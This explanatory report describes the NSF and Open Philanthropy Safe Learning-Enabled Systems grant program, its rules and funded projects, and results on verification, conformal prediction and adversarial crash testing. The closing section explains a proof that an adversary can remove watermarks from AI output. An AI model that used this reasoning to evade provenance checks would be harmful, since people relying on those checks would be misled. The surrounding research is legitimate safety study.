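# Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy program for machine-learning safety

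## What was the program, and who paid for it?

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) was a program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities. NSF opened it in February 2023 with two private partners and planned to spend $20 million over two rounds of grants. The grants were for research on systems with machine-learned parts, particularly on how developers can show with rigorous evidence that such systems are safe to use.

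One partner was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which looks for promising causes and recommends grants to donors. The other was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The reporter Rebecca Heilweil noted these links in FedScoop's *Director of NSF’s AI division discusses the tech’s limits and opportunities*, which cites the partnership as one sign of how widely the agency was now working on AI.

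NSF set out the program in a 2023 solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which invited proposals and set the rules for them. It defines a learning-enabled system as one that contains machine-learning components. The usual example is a self-driving car, in which a trained network labels what the cameras pick up and other software uses those labels to decide whether to brake. NSF also had medicine, criminal justice and finance in mind. It was worried about crashes and wrong predictions, but also about failures that nobody notices at the time, such as a model that assigns high confidence to a prediction about an input unlike anything in its training data, or one that competently pursues an objective its developers never intended.

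### Why a good test score is weak evidence

Developers normally judge a machine-learning model by training it on part of their data and counting how often it gets the rest right. This score is a fair estimate of future accuracy only if the inputs the model meets in use come from the same distribution as the test data. Often they don't, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. For example, a self-driving car trained only on images of sunny streets will eventually drive in snow, and its score on sunny streets doesn't show how well it will drive there.

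Even without any shift, it takes a very large number of test cases to show that a model's error rate is very low. If a model handles n independent test cases without an error, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. Ten thousand flawless cases support a claim of fewer than 3 errors in 10,000, and a claim of fewer than one error in a billion would take about three billion.

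Safety-critical systems are commonly required to have a failure rate of no more than one in a billion, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of engineers and computer scientists. The committee compared this with the best accuracy it knew of on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, which was 97.0 percent. That is 3 errors in 100, or thirty million times the permitted rate. The comparison is loose, since ImageNet accuracy counts errors per picture while aviation engineers usually apply the one-in-a-billion figure to an hour of flight, but the gap is too large for a change of units to close. The committee also found that current machine-learning components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Failing on one picture in 100,000 hardly changes a model's average score, even though that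 picture may show a child in the road.

NSF also doubted the obvious alternative, proving that the system behaves safely on every possible input, and warned applicants that this may be difficult or impossible for learned components. One reason is that nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian is in terms of pixels, so there is no precise statement to prove. NSF proposed an approach between the two, in which researchers would systematically generate test conditions from realistic but somewhat pessimistic operating environments and add monitoring to catch unforeseen hazards while the system runs.

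NSF also asked for "end-to-end" safety guarantees, covering the whole system in use, not just the learned part. The National Academies committee reasoned similarly. If no existing method can make a car's image classifier reliable enough by itself, engineers can add radar and lidar that still work when the camera fails, or have the classifier estimate its uncertainty on each image so that the car can switch to a cautious action when it is high. A component with a 3 percent error rate can be part of a much safer system, provided that the backups do not fail on the same occasions and the system detects the error in time.

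### How the program came about

In February 2022, a year before the program opened, Open Philanthropy recommended a $309,441 grant to the National Academies, a private institution that advises the country on science, engineering and medicine, for research on machine learning in safety-critical settings. Good Ventures lists the same grant. The grant led to the 2025 study on machine learning in safety-critical systems. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the study's committee. Most of the other members came from universities, and one each came from IBM and Microsoft.

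The committee described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, after both of the NSF program's deadlines had passed, so its report cannot have guided the solicitation. The report can be read as a second opinion on the same problem. The committee called for methods to represent and calibrate uncertainty, verification that scales to larger networks, ways to detect when a model has learned a spurious correlation, and measures of safety specific to an application. Much of this overlaps with what NSF had asked for two years earlier. The opinion was not entirely independent, because Open Philanthropy paid for it and Pappas also developed one of the NSF-funded projects with a Pennsylvania colleague, Nikolai Matni, as Jillian Mallon reported for the university's robotics laboratory.

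The committee defined safety as the protection of people, property and the environment from physical harm. It concentrated on systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid rather than chatbots. It explicitly excluded the broader debate known as "AI safety", although it added that those concerns may well deserve urgent attention. Yet Open Philanthropy had filed the grant under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and it later filed its grant for the NSF program there too. Its public records of the two grants are a couple of sentences each and do not explain the choice. A plausible reading is that it expected methods for making today's systems dependable to carry over to more powerful ones, or at least to draw more academics toward the problem.

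Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, announced the program to safety researchers in February 2023 and said the talks with NSF had taken about a year. He thanked Open Philanthropy for funding a portion of the program and called that support essential. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) wrote that it had helped to initiate the fund and advise on it. NSF named only the two funders as its partners, so the evidence for the center's role in starting the program is its own account. It is also unclear how essential Open Philanthropy's support was. Without outside money, NSF might have declined to run any such program, or it might have run a smaller or later one.

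NSF posted the solicitation on February 27, 2023, and held a webinar for prospective applicants on April 5. The first batch of proposals was due on May 26, 2023, and the second on January 16, 2024.

NSF officials explained their interest without much reference to advanced AI. Michael Littman, a Brown University computer scientist who then headed NSF's main division for AI research, told Federal News Network in 2023 that the problem was to build software that is safe when first deployed and stays safe as it adapts to new data. NSF compared this with the problem of keeping bridges and airplanes safe. Engineers know that metal weakens with use, and they plan inspections accordingly. A system that keeps learning is harder because use can make it better or worse, and the version inspected before deployment may no longer exist a month later.

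Littman put much of the blame on data. He argued that models trained on biased or narrow data take shortcuts: "Fundamentally, these are lazy systems." Federal News Network gave the example of face recognition, where training on 120 faces spread evenly across skin tones works better than training on 10,000 white faces. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports that Littman told a conference later that year that civil engineers have a long history of failed projects to learn from, but the habits they developed as a result have not fully carried over to software.

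When NSF announced the first awards, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the funding was also meant to signal to AI researchers that NSF considers safety paramount. Such a signal matters more from NSF than from most funders, because the agency has no researchers of its own and can influence a field only through its grants.

Littman's remarks don't conflict with Open Philanthropy's reasons, but he was talking about software already in use or close to it, while Open Philanthropy's stated concern was with AI systems more advanced than any that existed. The solicitation was broad enough to cover both kinds of system.

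### The money

NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024 (the US government's fiscal year ends on September 30), on about nine awards a year. It offered grants in two sizes:

| | Foundation projects | Synergy projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1.5 million |
| Duration | up to three years | up to four years |
| Awards per deadline | up to five | up to four |

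At the maximum award size, five Foundation projects would cost $4 million and four Synergy projects $6 million, which adds up to the $10 million for one round. NSF had therefore budgeted for nine full-sized grants per round, and could fund more only if some applicants asked for less. All the awards depended on the availability of funds, as is usual for federal grant programs.

Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned $20 million total, and noted that NSF would pass the money on to research projects through its own awards. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the same grant, dated April 2023. The $5 million would cover six Foundation projects at the maximum budget, or three Synergy projects.

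No second grant to NSF for the program is known. Good Ventures lists more than 2,200 grants, so a later payment under another title is possible, but nothing in the solicitation or in Open Philanthropy's record of the grant suggests one. If the April 2023 grant was the only one, taxpayers were to supply the remaining $15 million, or three dollars for every philanthropic dollar. The accounts cannot show whether the grant caused NSF to spend that federal money on safety.

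NSF funded more than $800 million of AI-related activities in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media, so a year of the program came to little more than 1 percent of its AI spending. The grant was more substantial for the donors. Many of the AI grants Good Ventures recorded that spring were for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, although it dated a $5.5 million grant to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, to the same month as this one.

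### Who decided what

The donors covered a quarter of the program's cost, but under the terms of the solicitation they had no say in who received the money.

Proposals went to NSF, where a program officer checked for conflicts of interest and picked the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts. The reviewers judged each proposal on NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and benefit to society, and on others written for this program. The program officer weighed their advice, which was not binding, and made a recommendation to a division director, who approved or declined the proposal. A grants officer then checked the business side and issued the award. Only the grants officer could commit NSF's money.

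NSF stated that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would "only observe" the review process and that NSF would make the award decisions. The two donors had access to the proposals, the panels' summaries, and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. Once a project was under way, NSF would share information from the project's annual and final reports with both donors.

NSF treats reviews as confidential, and applicants normally see only those of their own proposals. This access meant that the donors could learn which American academics wanted to work on safety, what they proposed to do, and what experts thought of it, including when NSF turned the proposal down. A grantmaker with its own program in the same area could clearly use that knowledge. An observer's presence can also affect a discussion, though there is no evidence that this happened here.

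NSF also barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. Without that rule, an applicant could have signaled the donors' approval to the reviewers. Grantees had to acknowledge the support of NSF and its partners in their publications and reports. NSF's suggested wording described the philanthropic money as funds provided to NSF, not to the researchers.

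The law on gifts may help explain the arrangement. Under section 1870(f) of title 42 of the U.S. Code (2010), NSF can use donated funds only if the donor requires nothing more than that they serve one or more of the agency's general purposes. Certain prize competitions are exempt. NSF still tells donors that it treats their contributions as unconditional gifts. If the $5 million came in under this section, a donor's veto over individual awards would have been hard to reconcile with the rule.

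But NSF also enters into what it calls direct partnerships, in which it says outside organizations commit money or expertise and help shape a program. SLES looks like one of these. Such a partner can have a real say in what a program is about without helping to choose the winning proposals, and in the solicitation NSF described the program as building on the joint goals of NSF and the two donors. Any influence Open Philanthropy had on the research therefore probably came mostly during the year of negotiation, before anyone had submitted a proposal.

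## What research did it ask for, and which projects did it fund?

The solicitation that came out of those negotiations asked for methods of designing and checking safe systems. NSF wanted these methods to apply to more than one problem and to work on state-of-the-art learning systems. Universities and nonprofit research organizations in the United States could apply. Companies were ineligible, but their employees could join a university's project as consultants or unpaid collaborators.

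NSF's stated criterion for success was that developers of future systems should be able to explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in an unpredictable environment, and back that explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise safety specification. The evidence could come from mathematical proof, analysis backed by experiments, or both.

The informal half matters because a proof covers only what is in the specification. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop that brought the funded researchers together, gives the example of a rule that a self-driving car never exceeds the speed limit. An engineer can state that rule exactly and check it, but a car that obeys it can still hit a cyclist. The report contrasts this rule with the requirement that "bad things do not happen", which covers everything but which nobody can check.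 Somebody therefore has to argue, in ordinary language, that meeting the specification is enough to make the car safe on real roads.

The test is less useful for judging the program itself, because it concerns what developers will be able to do at some unstated future date, and NSF attached no number to it. Every project could finish its planned work without anyone knowing whether the program had succeeded.

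### The four parts of a proposal

Applicants had 15 pages to describe their project, with sections headed "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation". If one of these was missing, NSF would return the proposal without review.

One funded project, SpecsRL at the University of Pennsylvania, uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Jillian Mallon reports in the GRASP Lab's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that the team will train a kitchen robot to cook pasta and set a table.

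Under "Components", applicants described the learned parts of their system and justified using them. Learned parts are easy to justify in a kitchen robot, because boiling water is as hard to define in terms of pixels as a pedestrian is.

In the "Rationale", applicants explained in plain language what end-to-end safety meant for their system and why it mattered. They could define safety mathematically, with allowance for error, or empirically. The Penn team planned a logic-based language for specifying which steps the robot must complete, in what order, and what it must avoid. Visual examples would connect its words to camera images, so the robot could tell whether it was spilling the water it poured.

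Applicants used the "Safety Plan" to name the conditions under which their system should be safe and the techniques they would use to assess how safe it was. Any guarantee applies only under those conditions. A robot that is safe in a tidy kitchen with one adult may be dangerous with a toddler on the floor. The Penn team planned to estimate the robot's uncertainty, monitor it while it worked and stress-test it. Dinesh Jayaraman, one of the investigators, told the GRASP Lab that the team would construct laboratory settings in which the robot would fail if it was ever going to fail in the real world, and that part of the difficulty is knowing where it would fail.

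"Validation" covered the evidence that all this works, from simulations, prototypes and actual systems, which could be small-scale. Synergy projects, which had budgets above $800,000, had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system, and NSF would return a proposal unread if it had no plan for doing so. The plan for SpecsRL, a Synergy project, ends with trials in a mock kitchen on campus.

This rule guards against methods that work in a simulator only because the simulator leaves out the conditions that would make them fail. It is much more demanding for a robotics team, which needs hardware and a place to run it, than for a team studying language models, whose actual system is software.

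### What was in scope

NSF took a broad view of safety that included robustness, resilience to rare extreme events, safe behavior in unfamiliar settings and reliability when people make mistakes. It suggested better monitoring and said that researchers may sometimes need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic to find problems that external testing would miss. The program also covered systems that competently pursue unintended objectives and general-purpose models that others later adapt to many uses.

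NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. A network that recognizes more pedestrians on a standard test may well make a car safer, but developers already have commercial reasons to build one. Without this exclusion, almost any machine-learning project could have qualified. Alur and colleagues make a related argument for public funding: companies give safety less priority because it is hard to turn into revenue. That argument is consistent with the exclusion, though Rajeev Alur led SpecsRL and so had an interest in the conclusion.

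NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, and did not explain why. This kept the program focused on accidents. The exclusion still allowed artificially difficult tests. For example, a University of Virginia project has "adversarial scenarios" in its title, but the adversary is software that searches for traffic situations a self-driving car handles badly.

Some of the funded work involves actions that could be called either a shift in the data or an attack. Hanghang Tong of the University of Illinois studies hazards that include changes in a model's input data. Tong's example is fraudsters who change their behavior to evade a detector, according to *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024). Similarly, *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* (Zhang, 2025) covers people who manipulate their data to qualify for welfare programs.

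By February 2025 the program's investigators were openly discussing security. The agenda in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* included a working group on attacks and defenses for language models and AI agents. The organizers had invited many outside researchers and wanted to broaden the program's scope, so this does not show that NSF had changed its funding rules.

### The first round

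NSF announced the first awards on October 31, 2023. It had planned to fund nine projects with $10 million, but it funded 11 with $10.9 million, about $1 million each.

| Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin-Madison | Detect data unlike what a model normally meets |
| Princeton University | Monitor self-driving cars and home robots, and intervene when necessary |
| Virginia Tech; University of California, Berkeley | Keep power systems with learned parts safe during rare events |
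| University of Michigan; Arizona State University; Ohio State University | Provide safety guarantees for reinforcement learning |
| University of Pennsylvania | Train robots from precise specifications (SpecsRL) |
| Harvard University | Develop checks and fail-safes for generative AI, with mathematical assurances |
| University of Illinois; University of South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes and obstacles |
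| University of Pennsylvania; University of California, Berkeley | Link safety monitoring during use with design beforehand |
| University of Virginia | Find rare, realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, and repair it |
| University of Nebraska-Lincoln; Augusta University | Assess autonomous systems with both yes-or-no verdicts and numerical measures |
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); University of Illinois | Verify and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences |

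Foundation projects were capped at $800,000 each, so 11 of them could have cost at most $8.8 million. At least three of the 11 funded projects must therefore have been Synergy projects. Penn won a Synergy award for SpecsRL and a Foundation award for its joint project with Berkeley.

Going by NSF's summaries, eight of the projects concern control, robots, vehicles or power systems. The Wisconsin project concerns unfamiliar data, and two concern generative AI: Harvard's and the joint UCLA and Illinois project. These groupings are rough, since a method for detecting unfamiliar data could help a chatbot as well as a car. None of the 11 summaries is mainly about criminal justice, medicine or finance, all of which NSF had named in the solicitation, and none mentions interpreting a model's internal logic.

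The researchers' backgrounds probably explain much of this. According to Alur and colleagues, most of the program's investigators come from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, the study of computers that control physical machinery. People in these fields are used to specifying exactly what a machine must never do, so the required sections of a proposal suited them. Proposals were also due only six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left little time to develop new research on chatbots. The list of funded projects doesn't show how many proposals on language models NSF declined.

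### The second round

NSF's program page links to the official list of funded projects, which is the authority on any doubtful case. The agenda for the ASSET Center's workshop, which was also the program's investigator meeting, helps to identify the second-round projects. It lists 21 short talks by investigators from both rounds. Twelve of the speakers match projects announced in 2023, by title or by university, and the other nine speakers' projects appear to be from the second round.

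Five of these nine projects deal with robots, vehicles or other agents that act on their own:

- At Purdue University, Tianyi Zhang is working on ways to test, debug and repair self-driving software in near-collisions. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the difficulty to the number of interacting modules and the enormous number of possible traffic scenarios.
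- Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, propose to combine systems that learn to predict their surroundings with systems that learn directly which actions pay off. They plan experiments in a scaled-down city with robotic cars.
- Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche (2025), in *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, want caregivers to teach home robots chores by demonstration. Even a dozen demonstrations may be too many to ask for, and the home has no simulator to practice in.
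- Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, deals with networks of agents, for example in warehouses or wildfire prevention.
- Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *No Bad Surprises*, aim to bring an agent's norms into line with what its designers expect. One of their examples of a bad surprise is a self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones.

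A University of Utah project most closely matches NSF's concern about unintended objectives. Daniel Brown studies systems that use human feedback to learn a reward function, a formula for scoring behavior. If a system learns the wrong formula, getting better at maximizing its score can make its behavior worse. In *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, Brown (2025) aims to bound how well such a system will perform and to develop short tests of whether its goals match a person's.

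The remaining three projects are further from robotics. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) is about graph neural networks, which learn from linked data such as financial transactions. *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* (Zhao, 2025) covers how to edit large models and merge the skills of several into one. It is the closest of the nine projects to NSF's interest in adapting a model's internal logic. Xueru Zhang of Ohio State University studies how automated decisions change the behavior of the people they affect, which in turn changes the data the system receives next.

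The evidence that these are second-round awards varies, but records on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, confirm this for Purdue and Georgia Tech. The funding figures come from Georgia Tech's announcement *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, the University of New Hampshire's record *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, Brown's curriculum vitae and the Illinois article by Adams.

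| Institutions | Evidence for the award | Known funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue University | Award 2416835, October 2024 to September 2027 | Unknown | CPS-VO |
| Cornell University; Georgia Tech | Awards 2415478 and 2415479; the Georgia Tech award runs from October 2024 to September 2027 | $400,000 for Georgia Tech | Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis; CPS-VO; Georgia Tech |
| University of New Hampshire | Award 2417003, September 2024 to August 2028 | $1,499,417 | Begum and colleagues; University of New Hampshire |
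| University of Illinois (graph networks) | Program label; grant reported in September 2024 | $800,000 | Tong and He; Adams |
| University of Utah | Program label; 2024 to 2027 | $439,425 | Brown |
| University of Southern California | Program label | Unknown | Lindemann |
| Oregon State University; University of Texas at Austin; University of Massachusetts Amherst | Investigator talk | Unknown | ASSET Center |
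| University of Illinois (model editing) | Investigator talk | Unknown | ASSET Center |
| Ohio State University | Investigator talk | Unknown | ASSET Center |

The last two rows are the least certain. Illinois and Ohio State also took part in first-round projects, so a speaker from either university might belong to one of those. But the speakers' subjects don't match any of the 2023 summaries, so new awards are more likely.

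The list may also be incomplete. The agenda has no investigator talk for the Princeton project from the first round, so a second-round project could easily be missing too. One candidate is a University of Delaware project by Peng, Shi and Yang. *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* describes their work on making a self-driving car's model, hardware and operating system safe together. The title resembles the program's name, but Xi Peng presented a poster at the workshop rather than an investigator talk, and no award number links the project to the program.

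The known amounts total about $3.1 million and cover three whole projects and part of a fourth. After the first round, NSF had $9.1 million of its planned $20 million left. Nine projects could have used all of that, but if Cornell received as much as Georgia Tech, the five with no known budget would have had to average about $1.1 million, so at least three of them would have to be Synergy projects. NSF may equally have funded projects missing from the list or spent less than it planned.

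If the list of nine second-round projects is right, the program funded 20 projects, 13 of which concern control, robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous agents. The second round was somewhat more varied, with five such projects out of nine, compared with eight out of 11 in the first.

### What became of the call and the awards

NSF has since archived the solicitation and lists no later call on the program's page. It does link to newer versions of other programs, as on the archived page for *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs, Large Projects*. A third call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems therefore probably never appeared under that name. The solicitation had provided for only two rounds, so NSF did not necessarily cut the program short. After both rounds, Alur and colleagues still argued that a research program focused on AI safety would help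 bring the separate research communities together.

Many of the projects should still be running in December 2026. The second-round awards with known end dates run until 2027 or 2028. SpecsRL, a Synergy project, began in October 2023 and could last up to four years. Foundation projects that started then would have reached their three-year limit in the fall of 2026, unless NSF extended them.

Nebraska's first-round award may have moved to another university with its lead investigator. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) gives the award number as 2331937. FindGrants, a commercial site for grant seekers, lists a closely matching abstract under NSF award 2612141, with funding of up to $400,000 and an end date of July 2027. A move would explain the new number, but the listing names no institution.

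NSF requires investigators to file a final report and a public summary of outcomes within 120 days after a grant ends. For three-year projects that began in October 2023 and received no extension, those summaries are due by about the end of January 2027.

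## What have the funded projects found?

Several projects have published results before their final reports. The results range from mathematical proofs to crash counts in a simulator. The proofs and calculated probabilities hold only under certain assumptions.

### How past errors can bound the next one

SpecsRL, the University of Pennsylvania's kitchen-robot project, has the word "conformal" in its full title. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to bound its next error, without assuming anything about how the model works. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites work that applies it to robots moving through crowds and to planning for several robots at once.

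Suppose a robot predicts where a person's hand will be in one second, and its designers want a safety margin that is too small at most 10 percent of the time. They record 99 predictions on cases the model did not see in training and measure how far off each one was. The margin is the 90th smallest error. In general, with n cases and a tolerated failure rate of α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

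We can see why this works by adding the error on the next prediction to the list, which makes 100 errors. If old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, so the margin is big enough with at least 90 percent probability.

Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability. Suppose the old errors were spread evenly between 0 and 10 centimeters, which puts the margin at about 9. The robot then moves to a home with small children, whose hands are harder to predict, and its errors spread evenly between 0 and 20 centimeters. The same margin now covers the error only 45 percent of the time, and the calculation does not detect the drop. A robot that keeps learning can cause such a shift, because each change in its behavior leads it into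 new situations.

The guarantee is also an average over cases. If one encounter in ten is with a toddler, a margin that works 95 percent of the time around adults and 45 percent of the time around toddlers still satisfies it. As with ordinary testing, guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes a lot of data. The method gives a finite margin only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 999,999,999 cases for a failure rate of one in a billion.

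The GRASP Lab described SpecsRL when the work was just starting, and no conformal result from its mock kitchen is known.

### Training a controller on many versions of a machine

Penn's other first-round project, led by Nikolai Matni, has published a theorem. Matni told the GRASP Lab that designers can prepare a robot for "known unknowns" before deployment, for example by randomizing the environments it trains in. In this technique, called domain randomization, robotics researchers train a controller in simulation while varying physical parameters such as friction, hoping that it will then work on a real machine whose parameters they know only roughly. It often does, but nobody had a good theory of how much to vary the parameters.

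*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges the program's award 2331880, studies a simple class of systems. In these systems the next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, where x is the current state (say, position and speed), u is the controller's action, and A and B are unknown matrices. The controller sets u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix. A good K keeps the long-run average cost low, where the cost grows with the square of the deviations and the square of the effort used to correct them.

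An engineer first runs N experiments with random actions and uses the results to estimate A and B. The engineer then computes a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values. Domain randomization samples many systems evenly from this region and picks the K with the lowest average cost across them. The alternatives are to treat the estimate as exact or, in robust control, to choose K for the worst system in the region.

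A controller designed for the estimate alone can fail to stabilize the true system. In a one-variable example from the paper, the true system multiplies any deviation by 1.05 at each step, but the engineer estimates 1.01. The best controller for the estimate subtracts 0.0424 times the deviation. If the estimate were right, each step would multiply deviations by 0.968 and they would die out, but in the true system the factor is 1.008, so they grow without limit. Robust control avoids this because it must stabilize every system in the region.

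The theorem bounds the excess cost, which is how much worse the chosen K is than the best possible one. With domain randomization, the excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and for large N no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Fujinami and colleagues also improved the best known rate for robust control from 1/√N to 1/N, though its leading term is at least as large as domain randomization's and probably larger.

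But the theorem applies only once N passes a threshold, and the proof requires a higher threshold for domain randomization than for trusting the estimate. The proof could not rule out the case that matters most for safety, in which a controller does well on average across the region but very badly near the true system.

Their simulations were more encouraging. Over 500 random runs on a system with three state variables, domain randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments to stabilize the system than trusting the estimate did. Domain randomization then improved faster than robust control. It also beat trusting the estimate on a simulated pendulum when data was scarce, although the theorem doesn't cover pendulums because they aren't linear.

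The result assumes that the real machine belongs to the family of systems the engineer samples from. Matni's example of useful safety data was a four-legged robot stepping on a patch of water or oil, which may well take the robot outside that family. The bound also applies to a long-run average, so it doesn't limit the worst single swing.

Fujinami and colleagues had no proof that their algorithm for finding K converges. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) fills much of this gap with a different algorithm. Each step keeps the sampled systems stable and lowers their average cost, and under a further condition the algorithm reaches the best K at a steady rate. It isn't clear whether the program funded the 2026 work.

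### Computing the probability of failure

Most tools for verifying neural networks give a yes-or-no answer. *StarV*, a paper by Tran, Choi and colleagues on the Nebraska and Augusta team, presents software that also calculates how likely a failure is. The paper acknowledges award 2331937.

The user describes the uncertain input as a ProbStar, a set of possible values that follow a bell curve cut off at the edges. The software passes the set through the network layer by layer. Many networks use units that leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. When a set gives a unit both positive and negative numbers, the software splits the set in two and treats each part exactly. It then finds the parts that reach an unsafe output and adds up their probabilities.

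To check behavior over time, the software computes such sets for each time step and checks them against a formula built from terms like "always" and "eventually". All the sets depend on the same random quantities, so the formula becomes a set of inequalities on those quantities, and the software computes the probability that these inequalities hold.

The number of pieces is a problem. Tran and colleagues tested networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One network, with about 300 neurons, produced 376,352 pieces, of which 80,621 were unsafe. After 21 minutes, the software put the probability of a violation at about 9 in a million. A faster mode, which drops unlikely pieces, took under four minutes but narrowed the probability only to between 4 in a million and 5.4 percent.

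The exact figure is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, the calculation leaves out the 1.3 percent of the original bell curve that lies beyond the cut-offs. If all of those inputs were unsafe, the true probability would be 1.3 percent, over a thousand times higher. Second, the figure doesn't match the result of random testing. Ten million random inputs produced 4 violations, but a true rate of 9 in a million should have produced about 90, a gap too large to be chance. Perhaps numerical errors built up over tens of thousands of small probabilities, or the two methods used slightly different distributions.

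The team also studied a learned cruise control that should stay a safe distance behind the car ahead. This distance is 10 meters plus 1.4 times the speed, or 52 meters at 30 meters per second. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025), a set of slides for the 2025 workshop, gives the probability that the gap becomes too short and stays so for five more steps. It was about 3 in a billion within 10 steps, 1.9 percent within 20 and 1.2 percent within 30. As the formula is written, the last two figures cannot both be right, because anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30.

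In *StarV*, the team checked another cruise-control property 7 to 15 times faster than an earlier method did. The paper reports a 95.12 percent probability that the property holds. The earlier method found that the property holds for every input in the set, so the remaining 4.88 percent is probably the part of the bell curve outside the set, not a chance of failure.

All of these probabilities require the user to know the distribution of the inputs. The cruise-control results also require the cars' motion to follow linear equations.

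*StarV* also gives yes-or-no verdicts for a much larger network, VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. In a little over two hours, the software proved that the classification of one image would stay the same if up to 3,000 pixels each changed by at most a thousandth of one brightness level, on a scale of 255 levels. Every competing tool ran out of memory or time on that case. An ordinary image file cannot store so small a change, so the proof is evidence that the method scales, but it is little evidence that a camera would be safe in the rain.

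### Learning to cause crashes

The University of Virginia's project looks for failures directly instead of attempting proofs. In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) trained one simulated car to hit another. The paper lists no award from the program, but Madhur Behl presented it in one of the investigators' talks listed on the ASSET Center's agenda.

The team trained the attacking car by reinforcement learning, with a large reward for a collision and small rewards for getting closer. The team added the small rewards because the attacker learned too slowly when rewarded only for collisions if the cars could start in many positions. After training, the attacker hit a car driven by fixed rules in 97 percent of episodes and one driven by a learned planner in 90 percent.

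These rates count every collision, including those in which the attacker speeds up and rams the other car from behind. Even a good driver can't always avoid that, so the rates don't show that the planners drive badly. Kulkarni and colleagues plan to reward only crashes that are clearly the tested car's fault.

They then trained the two cars in turn for five cycles. When the defending car trained only against the newest attacker, it stopped defending well against the earlier ones. The final version crashed in 20 percent of episodes against the latest attacker, but in 58 percent or more against each of the earlier four. Training against a random mix of all the attackers up to that point worked better, and cut the average crash rate from 64 to 38 percent. Most of that gain came in the first cycle, after which the rate fluctuated between 33 and 45 percent. Favoring the strongest attackers did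 not help, and the rate went from 56 to 58 percent.

The defending car had trained against all the attackers used in the final test, so the 38 percent figure doesn't measure how it would do against an unfamiliar one. The study covered only a two-lane highway with two cars and eight starting positions, and each planner had the exact positions of both cars, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors.

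### A limit on watermarks

The best-known result from Harvard's project on generative AI is about watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output that let someone with a secret key recognize the text or image as machine-made. A watermark is strong if nobody can remove it without making the output worse. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark can exist.

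One assumption is that an adversary can judge the quality of an output, which is plausible because judging an answer is usually no harder than writing one. The other is that a prompt has many acceptable answers, connected to one another by small changes that often preserve quality. The second assumption fails when a problem has a single correct answer in a fixed format, but then a watermark can't be hidden in the answer either.

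A usable detector must rarely flag text that the watermarked model did not write. A teacher who checks 1,000 honest essays with a detector that is wrong 1 percent of the time will accuse about ten innocent students. Keeping false alarms rare means that most acceptable answers to a prompt must be free of the watermark, and under the two assumptions an adversary can obtain one of these without losing quality. The negative result is stronger because the proof holds even when the detector can see the original prompt and keep its key secret, both of which should make watermarking easier.

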